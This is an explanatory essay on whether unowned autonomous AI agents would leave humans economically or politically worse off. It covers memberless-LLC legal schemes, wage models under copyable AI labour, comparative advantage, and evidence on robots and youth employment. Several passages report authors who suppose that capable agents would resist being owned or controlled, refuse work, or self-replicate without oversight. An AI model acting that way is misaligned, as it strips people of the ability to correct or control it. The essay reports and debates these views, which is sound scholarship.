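# Would Autonomous AI Agents in the Economy Leave Humans Worse Off?

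## What an unowned AI agent is, and what it would mean for people to lose out

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues goals over many steps and can act, buy and sell with little supervision. Today the law treats such agents as property, so whatever they earn goes to a person or a company. Some lawyers and economists have begun to ask what would happen if agents that belonged to no one worked, traded and held property alongside people. Their answers differ widely. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, want highly capable AI systems to have the right to own property and make contracts, because they think trade would give humans and AI systems a reason not to fight. LoPucki (2018), in *Algorithmic Entities*, thinks that companies controlled by software, with no human in charge, would make AI much more dangerous.

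Whether people would end up worse off depends on what "unowned" means in practice, and also on what "worse off" means. Neither is obvious.

### Tools, owned agents and unowned agents

*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes agents as systems that take a general instruction and then form and carry out complex plans, including ones that require doing business with others. One of its examples is an instruction to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months.

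If a shopkeeper runs that online shop herself and has an AI system write the product descriptions, the system is a tool. If she hands over the $100,000 and checks in once a month, while the system picks the stock, sets prices and negotiates with suppliers, it is an owned AI agent acting alone. The profit, debts and lawsuits are still hers. If there is no shopkeeper, and the same software runs the shop, pays its own running costs (mainly chips and electricity) out of sales, and keeps the rest to spend on whatever goals it has, it is an unowned AI agent, which some authors call "free".

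How independently an agent works is separate from who owns it, since a very capable agent can have an owner and a very simple one can have none. Ownership also doesn't guarantee obedience. Hadfield and Koh compare instructing an AI agent to writing a contract, because nobody can spell out every case in advance, so the owner can't be sure what the agent is optimising for. Ownership does determine who gets the money the agent earns and who is responsible for the damage it causes.

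In late 2026, agents can do a few hours of skilled work alone, but not reliably. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the coding agents used by the company's own researchers finished 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours. The rate varied greatly with the kind of work, and was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. These are OpenAI's estimates about its own products. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, found that models kept improving at tasks that a computer can grade, but when it asked them to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts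 in AI are Wrong*, argues that forecasts built on benchmarks badly overstate the length of the real research tasks that agents can finish. None of this evidence describes an agent that could run the shop unchecked for a year, though the OpenAI figures did rise steeply in seven months.

### How an agent could come to belong to no one

AI systems are legally property by default. Salib and Goldstein write that an AI system has no rights or duties of its own, and that the leaders of the company that made it decide what happens to it, including whether to reprogram it or turn it off. In *Autonomous Organizations*, a book on how software might use company law, Bayern concedes that a robot can't formally buy a house but argues that it can in practice.

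A legislature could give AI agents the private law rights that companies already have to make contracts, hold property and sue for harm. Salib and Goldstein propose this for the sake of human safety. In *Can AI Agents have Rights?*, Su and Teo (2026) offer arguments for rights that don't depend on whether an AI system can feel anything.

Bayern's own proposal needs no new law. It uses the limited liability company, or LLC, an American form of business whose owners ("members") can arrange its affairs largely as they please in a private contract called the operating agreement. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, sets out the procedure:

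1. A founder creates an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. She has the company adopt an operating agreement under which it does whatever a particular piece of software decides.
3. She transfers to the company the equipment that the software runs on and any intellectual property in it.
4. She withdraws, which leaves the company with no members.

If this works, software could make all the decisions for a company that has no human owner but can still own property, sign contracts and go to court. The software doesn't have to be sophisticated; Bayern's examples include a program that brokers cloud computing.

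The fourth step is the contested one. According to Bayern, Scherer (2018) objected in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* that courts would not let an LLC continue once its only member had left, partly because New York's statute defines an LLC as an organisation of "one or more persons". Bayern replies that the same statute also describes situations in which an LLC without members survives, and that Virginia lets an LLC form without members and sets no default time limit. Under the model statute that several states have followed, a company dissolves after 90 days without members, but Bayern reads this limit as a default that the operating agreement can change. He also points out that a dissolved company still exists while someone winds up its affairs, though that does little to help a business that is supposed to keep going.

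The founder can also avoid the argument. She can create two LLCs, make each a member of the other, and then withdraw from both, so that each company has a member but no human members. Or she can keep human members and make them powerless. Bayern imagines 1,000 strangers who each accept a small fee to join a company whose agreement requires 990 of them to approve any new business decision. Twenty of them have promised in advance to vote no, so in practice nobody can overrule the software. Only one state has to allow these arrangements, since under current law other states leave a company's internal governance to the state that chartered it.

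Bayern uses a story to question whether a judge would simply dismiss such an arrangement as absurd. An LLC controlled by a robot buys a house for $350,000, and the neighbours find out eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000. If the court dissolves the company, it's hard to say who should get the house, or what wrong the court has put right. The story shows how awkward it would be to unwind a business after months of trading. It is weaker evidence about what would happen if the question came up early or a legislature took an interest, and Bayern accepts that legislatures could repeal the provisions he relies on. He also accepts that such a company would remain open to regulation, lawsuits and dissolution by the state. It would need some way of hiring a lawyer, or it would lose every case by default.

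LoPucki thinks the technique works, and this alarms him. By his account, software can lawfully control most types of company in most countries. Companies can move quickly to another jurisdiction if a government cracks down, and governments (especially American ones) can't tell who controls the companies they charter. States also compete to register companies, which discourages any one of them from being strict. He predicts that companies without human controllers would do best in crime, because there would be no one to catch or punish. That prediction is speculative. He is more concrete about what a company's legal status would bring, including the right to spend money on political campaigns. An algorithm that controlled a company could also form more companies and put other algorithms in charge of them.

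Some of this is slowly moving from law reviews into practice. In *Autonomous Corporate Personhood*, Reyes (2021) reports that several American states have changed their business law to accommodate companies that operate entirely through computer code. Such companies can still have human investors, so these laws don't by themselves create unowned agents. Brensing (2026), who favours legal personhood for AI systems, reports that a pilot using limited companies in the European Union is under development.

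Software can also hold money without a company. A cryptocurrency is digital money that people transfer through a shared record instead of through a bank. A wallet is essentially a secret key, and whoever has the key can spend the coins. If a program generates its own key and no person has a copy, no person can spend or recover its money, no matter who legally owns it. LoPucki described autonomous online businesses that accept cryptocurrencies and contract with people for physical work, and he listed similar proposals for file storage, bike rental and vending machines.

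Wallet-holding software of this kind is unowned in fact but not in law. It can't sue a supplier who cheats it or register land in its own name, and the owner of the computer it runs on can usually shut it down. A company without human members would remove the first two limits, which is why the legal route matters even though software can already hold money.

### What counts as losing out

A hypothetical village has ten people who each earn $100 a day, for a total income of $1,000. Then AI agents arrive and total income rises to $20,000 a day, of which the agents keep $18,000 and the people receive $2,000. The average person's income has doubled to $200, but people's share of the total has fallen from 100% to 10%.

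This is a relative loss but not an absolute one. People suffer a relative loss when they end with a smaller share of income or influence, even if they are richer. They suffer an absolute loss when they end with less than they would have had without the agents. If the villagers' income would have grown to $250 without the agents, then $200 is an absolute loss, even though it is twice what they started with. The figures also have to allow for prices, because someone whose income doubles while their housing costs triple may well be poorer.

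For many goods, a relative loss is harmless. If bread is cheap and plentiful, it doesn't matter to a villager that an AI agent could afford a million loaves. Shares matter more when people and agents bid for something that nobody can produce more of, and they probably matter in politics too, where money can buy influence over the rules. Economic loss (lower wages, less wealth, less purchasing power) is therefore distinct from political loss, which is less control over what government does. People could suffer either without the other, at least for a while.

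People can also be better off on average while most of them are much worse off. Suppose two of the ten villagers own the land that the agents need, and each now receives $900 a day, while the other eight receive $25 each. The total is still $2,000 and the average $200. But those eight have lost three quarters of their income, and if subsistence (the income a person needs to live) is $30 a day, they can't survive without help.

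The landowners did well because their income came from rent. Pay for work depends on marginal product, the extra output from adding one more worker, machine or unit of a resource. If a bakery makes 200 loaves a day with two bakers and 250 with three, the third baker's marginal product is 50 loaves. In a competitive market, a baker's wage tends towards the value of those 50 loaves, minus the cost of flour and other inputs, since a bakery that paid more would lose money on him and one that paid less would lose him to a rival. Rent is the income from owning a fixed resource, an input whose supply nobody can expand at will. Land is the standard example. When more buyers want land, the supply stays the same, so the price rises and the owner earns more without working harder.

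Economists call the part of national income that pays for human work the labour share. People's share of total income also includes what they earn from the things they own. If machines did all the work and people owned all the machines, the labour share would be zero and people would still receive all the income. A collapse in the labour share hurts anyone who lives on wages, but whether humans as a group lose out depends on who owns the machines.

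### Two comparisons

If the village's agents produced the same $20,000 a day but belonged to the villagers, all of it would reach people, and the average income would be $2,000 a day instead of $200. Without AI labour, it would be $100. Unowned agents therefore double the average villager's income compared with a world without AI labour, but leave him with a tenth of what he would have if people owned the agents. People who agree on these numbers will call unowned agents a blessing if they make only the first comparison, and a catastrophe if they make only the second.

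The choice between the two comparisons also affects what we blame for a loss. If a translator loses her job because an agent does the work for a few cents, the cause is AI labour, and her loss is the same whether a technology company or the agent keeps the money. Ownership does affect what happens to the agent's profit, because an owner can spend it and a government can tax the owner on it. Many of the fears about unowned agents would apply equally if every agent had an owner, because they are about AI labour in general.

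Ownership of the agents may be very narrow. If two villagers own all the agents, the other eight may get $25 a day whether the agents have owners or not, and they would not benefit from the $2,000 average unless the two shared their income or the government taxed it. Su and Teo count the concentration of corporate power over AI among the reasons for giving agents rights. The village example also assumes that agents produce just as much, and behave just as peacefully, under either arrangement. Salib and Goldstein disagree, because they think highly capable agents with goals of their own would resist being property, leaving a choice between trade and a destructive conflict. If they are right, people could not get the $2,000 average by owning the agents, and the comparison between owned and unowned agents looks quite different.

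## Human wages when AI labour can be copied

If an AI agent can do a job, an employer has no reason to pay a person more than the agent costs for the same output. This ceiling on hourly wages depends on the price of an hour of AI work and on how much a person produces in an hour compared with the agent.

Suppose a person working at her best task produces a tenth as much per hour as an AI agent. If an AI agent rents for $50 an hour, an employer can replace an hour of her work with six minutes of AI work for $5, so she can earn at most $5 an hour. If the price of an AI hour falls to $1, she can earn at most 10 cents an hour, even though she is as productive as before.

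Copying pushes down the price of AI labour. It takes years to train a second accountant, but anyone with a trained AI system's files can start another copy within minutes. If an AI hour rents for $50 and costs $1 to run, each extra copy makes $49 an hour. People with access to the software will keep starting copies, and cutting prices to find customers for them, until the price is close to the running cost. But every copy needs chips. When chips are scarce, people who want to run copies bid against each other for them, and the running cost may be $50, nearly all of it chip rental. Then the price can't fall until someone builds more chips or finds a way to do the same work with fewer.

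Whether someone can live on 10 cents an hour depends on what else has become cheap. Say a baker makes 10 loaves an hour and an AI agent makes 100, and ignore the cost of flour and ovens. When an AI hour costs $50, a loaf costs 50 cents and she can earn $5 an hour. If the price of an AI hour falls to $1, a loaf costs 1 cent and she can earn only 10 cents an hour, which still buys ten loaves. But if her rent stays at $500 a month, she has to work 5,000 hours to pay it instead of 100, and a month has only about 730 hours. The wage ceiling hurts people most when they need things that AI labour can't make cheaper.

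### From helping workers to replacing them

The ceiling applies only to tasks that machines can do. When a machine does part of a job, it often makes the person's part more valuable. Hanson (2001), in *Economic growth given machine intelligence*, built a growth model that contains both effects. Its production equation is

Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ

where Y is output, L is labour, M is ordinary computers, K is all other capital (including education) and A is the general level of technology. The exponents set how strongly output responds to each input. Labour is the number of human workers plus the number of machines intelligent enough to replace them. The wage is labour's marginal product, which works out as α × Y / L.

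While a machine worker costs more than it would earn, nobody builds one. All workers are then human, so cheaper computers raise output per worker, and wages rise. Once computers are cheap enough, investors buy machine workers for as long as each one earns more than it costs. This increases the supply of labour until the wage has fallen to the cost of a machine worker. From then on, human wages rise and fall with the price of computers.

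Hanson uses numbers he considers conservative, including computer prices that halve every two years. In his model, world output grows by 4.3% a year before machines replace workers and by 45% a year afterwards. Wages then halve every two years along with computer prices, so a wage of $40 an hour would be $1.25 after ten years, in an economy about ninety times larger. Wages could fall below what a person needs to live on if a machine costs less to maintain than a person does. People as a group could still become much richer, but only if they kept a constant share of the capital.

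Some of this depends on convenient assumptions, such as investors being able to build new machines instantly. Hanson also cited a separate extrapolation of historical growth, whose median estimate was that the world economy would start doubling every one to two years around 2025. That hasn't happened, though he warned that the estimate was very uncertain. The wage mechanism doesn't depend on the date, and it still holds when he models computers taking over jobs one at a time instead of all at once.

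### The race between automation and investment

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) gives as much weight to the path of wages before full automation as to the end point. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can perform every task a human can. The paper divides work into very small tasks and ranks them by how much computing power a machine needs for each. Adding up a column of numbers ranks low, and walking over uneven ground on two legs ranks high. Machines can do every task below a certain line, which moves up over time, and only people can do the tasks above it. Finished goods require all the tasks, and more of one cannot easily make up for too little of another.

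Because machines are plentiful, automating one more task raises output and makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. But the workers who used to do that task move into the remaining ones and compete with the workers already there. Wages rise at first, then fall once the effect of this competition exceeds the gain. In an illustration with ten units of capital for each unit of labour, total wages climb until machines can do about 80% of tasks, and soon afterwards they drop by about 85%. Once machines can do more than ten elevenths of the tasks, workers are no longer scarce, and some of them work alongside machines in automated tasks and earn what an equivalent machine earns, which is again the wage ceiling.

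Investment delays the point at which labour stops being scarce. With K units of capital and L units of labour, that point comes when machines can do a share K/(K + L) of all tasks. The share is 50% when there are equal amounts of each, and about 99% when there is a hundred times as much capital as labour. Korinek and Suh therefore describe wages as the outcome of a race between automation and capital accumulation.

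Wages can rise forever if there are always enough tasks too complex for machines. If those tasks run out too quickly, wages eventually collapse. If there is a limit to how complex human tasks can be, machines will reach it, and wages will collapse no matter how much people save, because adding machines that can already do everything no longer makes human labour scarcer. Korinek and Suh justify this limit by pointing to the finite computing capacity of the human brain.

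They also simulate several scenarios. When full automation arrives after 5 or 20 years, output grows about ten times faster than under business as usual, and wages collapse as full automation approaches. When AI quickly automates many tasks but takes much longer to automate the remaining difficult ones, wages collapse and then recover once investment catches up. The 5 and 20 years are inputs taken from a 2023 guess by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, so the simulations don't forecast when any of this will happen.

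In the basic model, a "collapse" in wages means that, with other technology held fixed, workers earn the same when machines can do every task as when machines can do none. They lose the extra pay they got in between, when only they could do the remaining work. Korinek and Suh think the last 200 years belong to this in-between period, so people used to modern wages would suffer a large absolute loss.

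### Pay measured in computing power

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, works out what people earn after AI has become able to do all work. He assumes that the supply of computing power, or compute, keeps growing without limit. He then distinguishes bottleneck work, which the economy needs more of if it is to keep growing, from supplementary work, which it doesn't. Producing energy is probably a bottleneck, and arts and crafts are probably supplementary. In the long run AI does all the bottleneck work, although people may do some of it too. If every kind of work is a bottleneck, output is

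Y = A × (Q + H)

where Q is the total supply of compute, H is all human labour measured by the compute needed to replace it, and A is the output that one more unit of compute produces. People and computers no longer multiply each other's output. They simply add up.

When AI labour can be copied, a worker's pay is the value of the compute needed to replace her. If replacing an hour of a plumber's work takes three chip-hours, and each chip-hour would produce $20 of output elsewhere, the plumber earns $60 an hour. Her wage doesn't fall to zero, because the chips have other uses. But if the economy grows a thousandfold by adding chips, she still earns $60 an hour. People who do supplementary work earn less than the value of the compute needed to replace them, since otherwise someone would automate the work.

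The labour share falls towards zero if compute keeps growing while the population doesn't, though this may take a while. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second and that all the world's computers could perform about 10^21. On those figures, some of which date from 2023, the computers equal between 1,000 and 100,000 brains, in a world of about eight billion people. A computer that matches a brain's raw speed also may not be able to replace a worker.

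This loss is relative, and Restrepo argues that workers as a group don't lose in absolute terms. Suppose a representative group of workers moved to a zone without AI, where they could produce what they did before and earn their old wages. If wages outside were lower, moving people into the zone would raise total output, which is impossible if markets already use everyone as productively as they can. So total wages must be at least as high with AI as without it.

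The argument works only if compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs. A zone without AI still needs land and energy, and it would have to outbid the AI economy for them. Restrepo accepts this, but he expects AI to help expand the supply of both. He adds that the total of wages and returns to land would still rise. That gain could go to landowners rather than workers.

Another problem, which Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) point out in *Discussion*, a comment on Restrepo's work, is that he compares full automation with no automation, whereas today's economy is already partly automated. They consider the benefit to workers "much less assured" when the comparison is with today. The starting point matters because wages could rise a long way and then return to where they began, as they do in Korinek and Suh's model. A guarantee that wages won't fall below their initial level would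 still allow a large fall from the peak.

Wages can still fall for particular groups of workers. In Restrepo's model, when AI learns to do the last task that only one group could do, that group's pay drops to the cost of the compute needed to replace them. If chips are the main constraint, AI takes over the task only once wages have already reached that level, so pay falls gradually. If chips are plentiful and the main constraint is what the software can do, pay falls all at once.

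### Does comparative advantage protect wages?

A common reply is that people will still have work even if AI is better at everything. It relies on comparative advantage. A worker has a comparative advantage in a task if they give up less other work to do it than someone else would, even if they are worse at the task itself. Smith (2024) gives the best-known version of the argument in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*. Suppose one unit of compute produces $1,000 of value when AI uses it for a medical appointment and $2,000 when AI uses it for electrical engineering. A human doctor produces $200 of value in the same appointment. AI is five times better at medicine, but each appointment it takes on means giving up $2,000 of engineering, so it makes sense to leave the patient to the human doctor.

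In Salib and Goldstein's example, Alice is a tax lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, would need an hour and charge $300. Alice hires Betty because half an hour of her own time is worth $500. Their case for AI property rights depends on AIs having a similar reason to hire humans, because people with nothing left to sell couldn't trade.

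Both examples are right and consistent with the wage ceiling. Betty can charge up to $500 because Alice's time is so valuable. If Alice could bill only $100 an hour, half an hour would cost $50, and Betty couldn't charge more than that. Alice's time is valuable partly because there is only one of her. If she could copy herself for almost nothing, the copies would compete for legal clients until an hour of Alice's time cost little more than her upkeep, and a copy would do the tax return instead of Betty.

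Likewise, the doctor keeps her patients as long as the compute has another use worth more than $1,000. If compute became so plentiful that its next best use was worth $100, an AI appointment would cost $100. Hers is worth a fifth as much, so she could charge $20.

So the argument needs something that keeps AI labour scarce. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* makes the hopeful case that time limits humans while compute limits AI. Salib and Goldstein agree that copying removes the time limit for AI. They say AI must instead run short of something that human workers don't use much of, and must always have valuable uses for more of it. Chips meet the first condition because people don't need them to survive, but energy doesn't because people need it too. An AI system that was short of energy would do better to let people starve than to hire them.

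Smith accepts this point about energy. He notes that horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, yet most of them disappeared once cars arrived because the land and care they needed were worth more in other uses. His position is much less of a guarantee than his title suggests. In a 2026 repost, he stresses that he only ever claimed good jobs were possible, provided that some constraint limits AI and not people. He also favours laws to stop data centres from using too much land and energy.

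He is more confident that cheap compute won't undermine the argument. He argues that more AI makes society richer, and that a richer society spends more on the best uses of AI, so the opportunity cost of diverting AI to less valuable work keeps rising however much compute there is.

Restrepo's basic model leads to a different conclusion. Suppose AI did all the engineering and people did all the medicine. As compute grew, there would be a thousand times more engineering but the same number of medical appointments. Appointments would become so expensive that it would be profitable to move some compute into medicine, and after that nobody would pay a human doctor more than the cost of the compute needed to do the same work. Once AI does all the essential work, doubling the compute only doubles output, and the value of one more unit of compute stops rising. Restrepo adds that comparative advantage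 never required both sides to specialise. When a large country trades with a small one, the large country may produce both goods and set the prices.

Smith's optimism has better support if AI also speeds up research. Korinek and Suh find that automating innovation can raise all incomes, including wages. Restrepo's extended model, in which AI does scientific work, gives a similar result, because new knowledge makes every unit of compute and every hour of human work more productive. A person who produces a tenth as much as an AI agent then earns a tenth of a growing amount. But this gain from discoveries would have to outpace the fall in the price of AI labour relative to what people need to buy.

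How quickly that price will fall is uncertain. Smith points out that the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years, so chips aren't just energy in another form. Thompson and colleagues report that the yearly improvement in computing performance per dollar dropped from 48% in 1994–2004 to 8% in 2008–2013. They also cite an estimate that people will remain cheaper for decades at many tasks computer vision can already do, even if the cost of automation halves every year. But they also report that better algorithms between 2014 and 2023 were equivalent to a 22,000-fold increase in the compute used to train language models. That figure covers training AI systems rather than running them, but it suggests that AI labour could become much cheaper even if chips don't.

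Even if comparative advantage always leaves people something to do, it doesn't determine what they will earn. In *5 Quick Questions for … Economist Anton Korinek on AI* (Pethokoukis, 2022), Korinek responds to the argument by saying that trade can benefit both sides without paying enough for either to live on. If an hour of AI labour costs $1, an employer gains by hiring our worker for 9 cents, and she gains by accepting if her only alternative is nothing. Comparative advantage still holds, but she can't pay her rent. *Why I'm worried about job loss* makes the same point about the number of jobs and who gets the gains. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, a direct reply to Smith, objects that the idea relies on simplifying assumptions that fail when AI is very capable. The assumption that matters most here is that neither side can cheaply multiply its workers.

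### Work that people want from people

The ceiling applies only if buyers accept AI's output as the same product, and sometimes the person is part of the product. Thompson and colleagues give the example of athletes. Spectators want to see people struggle and win, so a machine that runs faster isn't a substitute at any price.

Demand for services from real humans could make a large difference to wages. In one version of Hanson's model, people value being served by a human, perhaps for status, and human labour's share of output falls from 25% to 5% instead of to zero. The economy still doubles every 27 months, compared with 18 months when machines can replace people everywhere, but wages rise with world output instead of falling with computer prices. Korinek and Suh find a similar effect from "nostalgic jobs", such as those of priests and judges, which society might reserve for humans. With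 enough of these jobs, wages can keep growing even when full automation is technically possible.

Restrepo is more doubtful. He asks whether you would insist on a human therapist if you could have an AI system that matched the best therapists in the world, knew you perfectly and was available at any hour. He treats the human touch as something AI can make up for with enough compute, so it raises the ceiling on human wages but doesn't remove it. This is fairly convincing for medicine, where patients mostly want to get well, but much less so for a football match or a wedding where the couple want their own priest.

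Nobody knows how large this demand would be, and Hanson's 5% is an illustration. A product can also be popular without creating many jobs, as in sport.

Human wages also depend on who has the money to spend. The village of ten people has a total income of $20,000 a day. If the villagers own the agents and spend 5% of that income on each other's services, they earn an average of $100 a day each from this work. If the agents are unowned and keep $18,000, the villagers have $2,000 to spend, and the same 5% brings them an average of $10 each. The agents could make up the difference only if they also wanted things done by humans. Salib and Goldstein suggest that AI systems trained on human writing might develop such a preference, but they describe the idea as speculative.

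### Does ownership change the wage?

For most other work, who receives the AI's pay makes no difference to human wages. In Hanson's model, investors can either own a machine worker and collect its wages or fund an autonomous machine that repays them from its earnings. Either way, they keep funding new machines until the earnings only just cover the cost, so human wages end up the same. If copying is free and there is plenty of competition, unowned agents affect wages in much the same way as owned agents.

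Unowned agents might, however, refuse work. An owner has reason to keep an agent working around the clock, while an unowned agent might spend half its time on its own projects. If many agents did this, fewer AI hours would be for sale, and the higher price would raise the ceiling on human wages. But a few willing agents that could copy themselves freely would bring the price back down, so refusal helps human workers only if it is nearly universal or if something limits copying. Salib has argued elsewhere that AI systems may have their own reasons not to copy themselves. He and Goldstein also oppose, on safety grounds, giving them a right to replicate without oversight. A limit on copying would also keep AI labour scarcer and human wages higher.

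Market power can raise the wage a human can earn. If one company controls the only AI system good enough for a job, it can charge $50 for an hour that costs $1 to run, and our worker can again earn up to $5. Customers pay for this through higher prices, and the economy produces less than it could. If an unowned rival offered the same work for $2, the most she could earn would fall to 20 cents. In this case, unowned agents would lower her wage by adding competition, unless they agreed among themselves to keep prices high.

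Smith's argument assumes that humans own AI and receive what it earns, so he worries that AI might one day successfully demand to own its means of production. If a company charges $50 for an hour of AI labour that costs $1 to run, the other $49 goes to its shareholders. An unowned agent with the same market power would keep that $49. But if the hour costs $50 because chips are scarce, an unowned agent that rents its chips would have to pay nearly all of the $50 to their owners, so the money would still reach people as long as people own the chips.

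## What automation has done to workers so far

The worst outcomes in models of full automation come when machines can do whole jobs. So far, machines have mostly taken over parts of jobs, and economists have measured the effects on workers. The longest record is for industrial robots. The evidence on generative AI, meaning systems such as ChatGPT that write text and computer code, covers only a short period and is disputed.

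### Industrial robots in America and Germany

The best-known American study is *Robots and Jobs* (2020), by Acemoglu and Restrepo. According to NBER's *Robots and Jobs in the US Labor Market*, they combined how quickly each industry adopted robots in other countries with where that industry's American workers lived. A town with many car workers therefore counts as highly exposed if foreign carmakers were installing robots quickly, whatever its own factories were doing. They used this measure because a factory may buy robots when business is booming or when it is in trouble, and either would distort a direct comparison of robot numbers and job losses across towns.

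The study covered 19 industries and 722 commuting zones (areas within which people travel to work). Between 1990 and 2007, American employers added about one robot per thousand workers. According to MIT Sloan, this lowered the share of people in work by 0.39 percentage points and wages by 0.77% in the average zone, compared with zones that had no exposure to robots. The fall in employment equals about six local jobs per robot. The national loss is smaller because people elsewhere benefit when one zone makes cheaper goods. MIT News puts it at about 3.3 jobs per robot, with wages down by roughly 0.4%. The national figures depend more on modelling because researchers can't compare the United States with an otherwise identical country without robots.

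*The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) used a similar method to study Germany between 1994 and 2014. Germany had several times as many robots per worker as the United States. Robots reduced manufacturing employment there, but total employment didn't fall because business services gained enough jobs to make up for it. Robots didn't make existing factory workers more likely to lose their jobs, and many of these workers moved to a different occupation with the same employer. The lost manufacturing jobs were ones that young people would otherwise have taken.

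Robots replaced factory work in both Germany and the United States, but what happened to the workers afterwards differed. German unions and works councils (elected bodies that represent a firm's employees) often accept lower wage growth in return for job security, which gives employers a reason to retrain people. American employers can dismiss workers more easily. German manufacturers also export a lot, so lower costs could win them foreign customers. These explanations are plausible, but two countries are too few to tell which of them matters.

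In the German regions most exposed to robots, output per worker rose while the labour share of income fell. Workers lost in relative terms, but total employment did not fall.

The American labour share has fallen too. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put it at about 54% in the business sector outside farming in late 2025, the lowest since its series began in 1947. It was above 60% for most of the second half of the twentieth century. Most of the fall came before ChatGPT, so generative AI can't be the main cause. Economists also point to foreign competition, weaker unions and the growth of a few very profitable companies.

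### A gap among young workers

AI can directly affect jobs only where firms use it, and until recently few did. In September 2023, when the Census Bureau first included AI in its survey of American businesses, 3.7% of firms used it, according to Employ America's *Don't Blame AI for the Rise in Recent Graduate Unemployment*. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, reports that the share of firms using AI later rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. The bureau changed its question in November 2025, as *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) notes, so the 2023 figure isn't strictly comparable with the later ones.

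*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides the most striking evidence of an effect on jobs. It uses records from the payroll company ADP that cover 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month up to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by their exposure to AI, meaning how much of the work a language model could take over or speed up.

Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as it did in the others. By the same measure, the shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the same exposed occupations grew by about 10%.

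Employers opened this gap by hiring fewer young people rather than by dismissing them. Base pay barely changed. Young people's employment fell most in occupations where people mostly get AI to do tasks for them, with no similar fall where they mostly use it as an aid. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of mass displacement. Employment rose by about 6% in the whole sample and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

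Government records show a similar pattern. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026) compares industries within American states. It finds that in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, employment of workers aged 22 to 24 fell by 12% in the industries most exposed to AI, mainly because employers hired fewer of them.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. They report several reasons for doubt, including that exposed occupations boomed during the pandemic and were already falling back before ChatGPT. Since the 2020 peak, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations has fallen by about 30 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. About 13 of those points reverse the boom, but the other 17 put relative employment below its pre-pandemic level, so a return to normal can't explain them.

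The effect of education is harder to separate from that of AI. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation cuts the shortfall in the most exposed fifth from 18 points to 9. Something other than AI may have hurt graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. But AI may also be best at the sort of knowledge people learn from textbooks, in which case the adjustment removes part of the effect of AI that it is supposed to isolate.

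Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was about 13 points in the ADP records but only 2 points in a national survey, the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, where it could easily be zero. The ADP sample overrepresents large firms and people in exposed occupations. This is probably the most serious problem with applying the 19% to all young Americans, although the survey comparison stops in 2024 and the gap in the ADP data has widened since.

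### Remote work as a rival explanation

Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, think that economists may be blaming AI for a drop in the hiring of beginners that remote work caused. Beginners need supervision and learn by watching colleagues, and both are harder when everyone is at home. Remote firms therefore have a reason to hire people who already know the job. The occupations that people can do from home are also largely the ones exposed to AI. The correlation between an occupation's suitability for remote work and its exposure to AI is 0.77, with software developers near the top on both measures and electricians near the bottom.

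Researchers examined 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. Taken alone, an occupation's exposure to either AI or remote work predicts the fall in junior hiring. Moving from an occupation well below average exposure to one well above it (two standard deviations) goes with a drop of around five percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When the researchers included both kinds of exposure in the same calculation, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply, and often they could not distinguish it from chance.

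The timing supports the remote-work explanation for the decline in junior hiring. According to *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, the junior share of new hires was already about five percentage points below its 2019 level when ChatGPT came out. The Harvard economist David Deming, who also suspects remote work, told OPB in *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) that the decline began about six months before the release.

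When Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the test on their own data, adjusting for remote work reduced their 18-point shortfall only to 15. They also found slower growth for young workers in exposed occupations that people can't easily do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. One team defines junior workers mainly by the level of the position and the other by age, which may explain part of the disagreement.

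The timing shows that something other than ChatGPT started the decline, but AI could still have deepened it later. Lambert and Schindler say they haven't ruled out large effects of AI on work. Their results cover only how firms divided hiring between junior and senior workers up to 2025.

### Studies that find little or nothing

*Will AI Replace Juniors?* (Rost and Stephany, 2026) reports that Fairlie and Wu (September 2026) found no significant relative increase in unemployment among recent American graduates. It also cites a German study in which the link between AI exposure and young people's employment was negative, but too weak to distinguish from chance after adjusting for remote work and the recession. According to EPI's *Class of 2026*, unemployment has also risen over the past three years among young workers without degrees, who are much less likely to work in occupations exposed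 to AI. A weak job market for all young workers would explain that rise better than AI would.

Employment in an occupation can fall without unemployment rising, though. A graduate who can't find a programming job and goes to work in a shop isn't unemployed, but she counts towards the ADP gap.

Most of these studies don't directly measure whether anyone's employer uses AI, but infer it from the kind of work people do. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, instead asked workers directly. In late 2024 they surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 exposed occupations including accounting, journalism and software development. They then linked the answers to official records of each person's pay and hours, and compared people who used chatbots with similar people who didn't, before and after the technology arrived.

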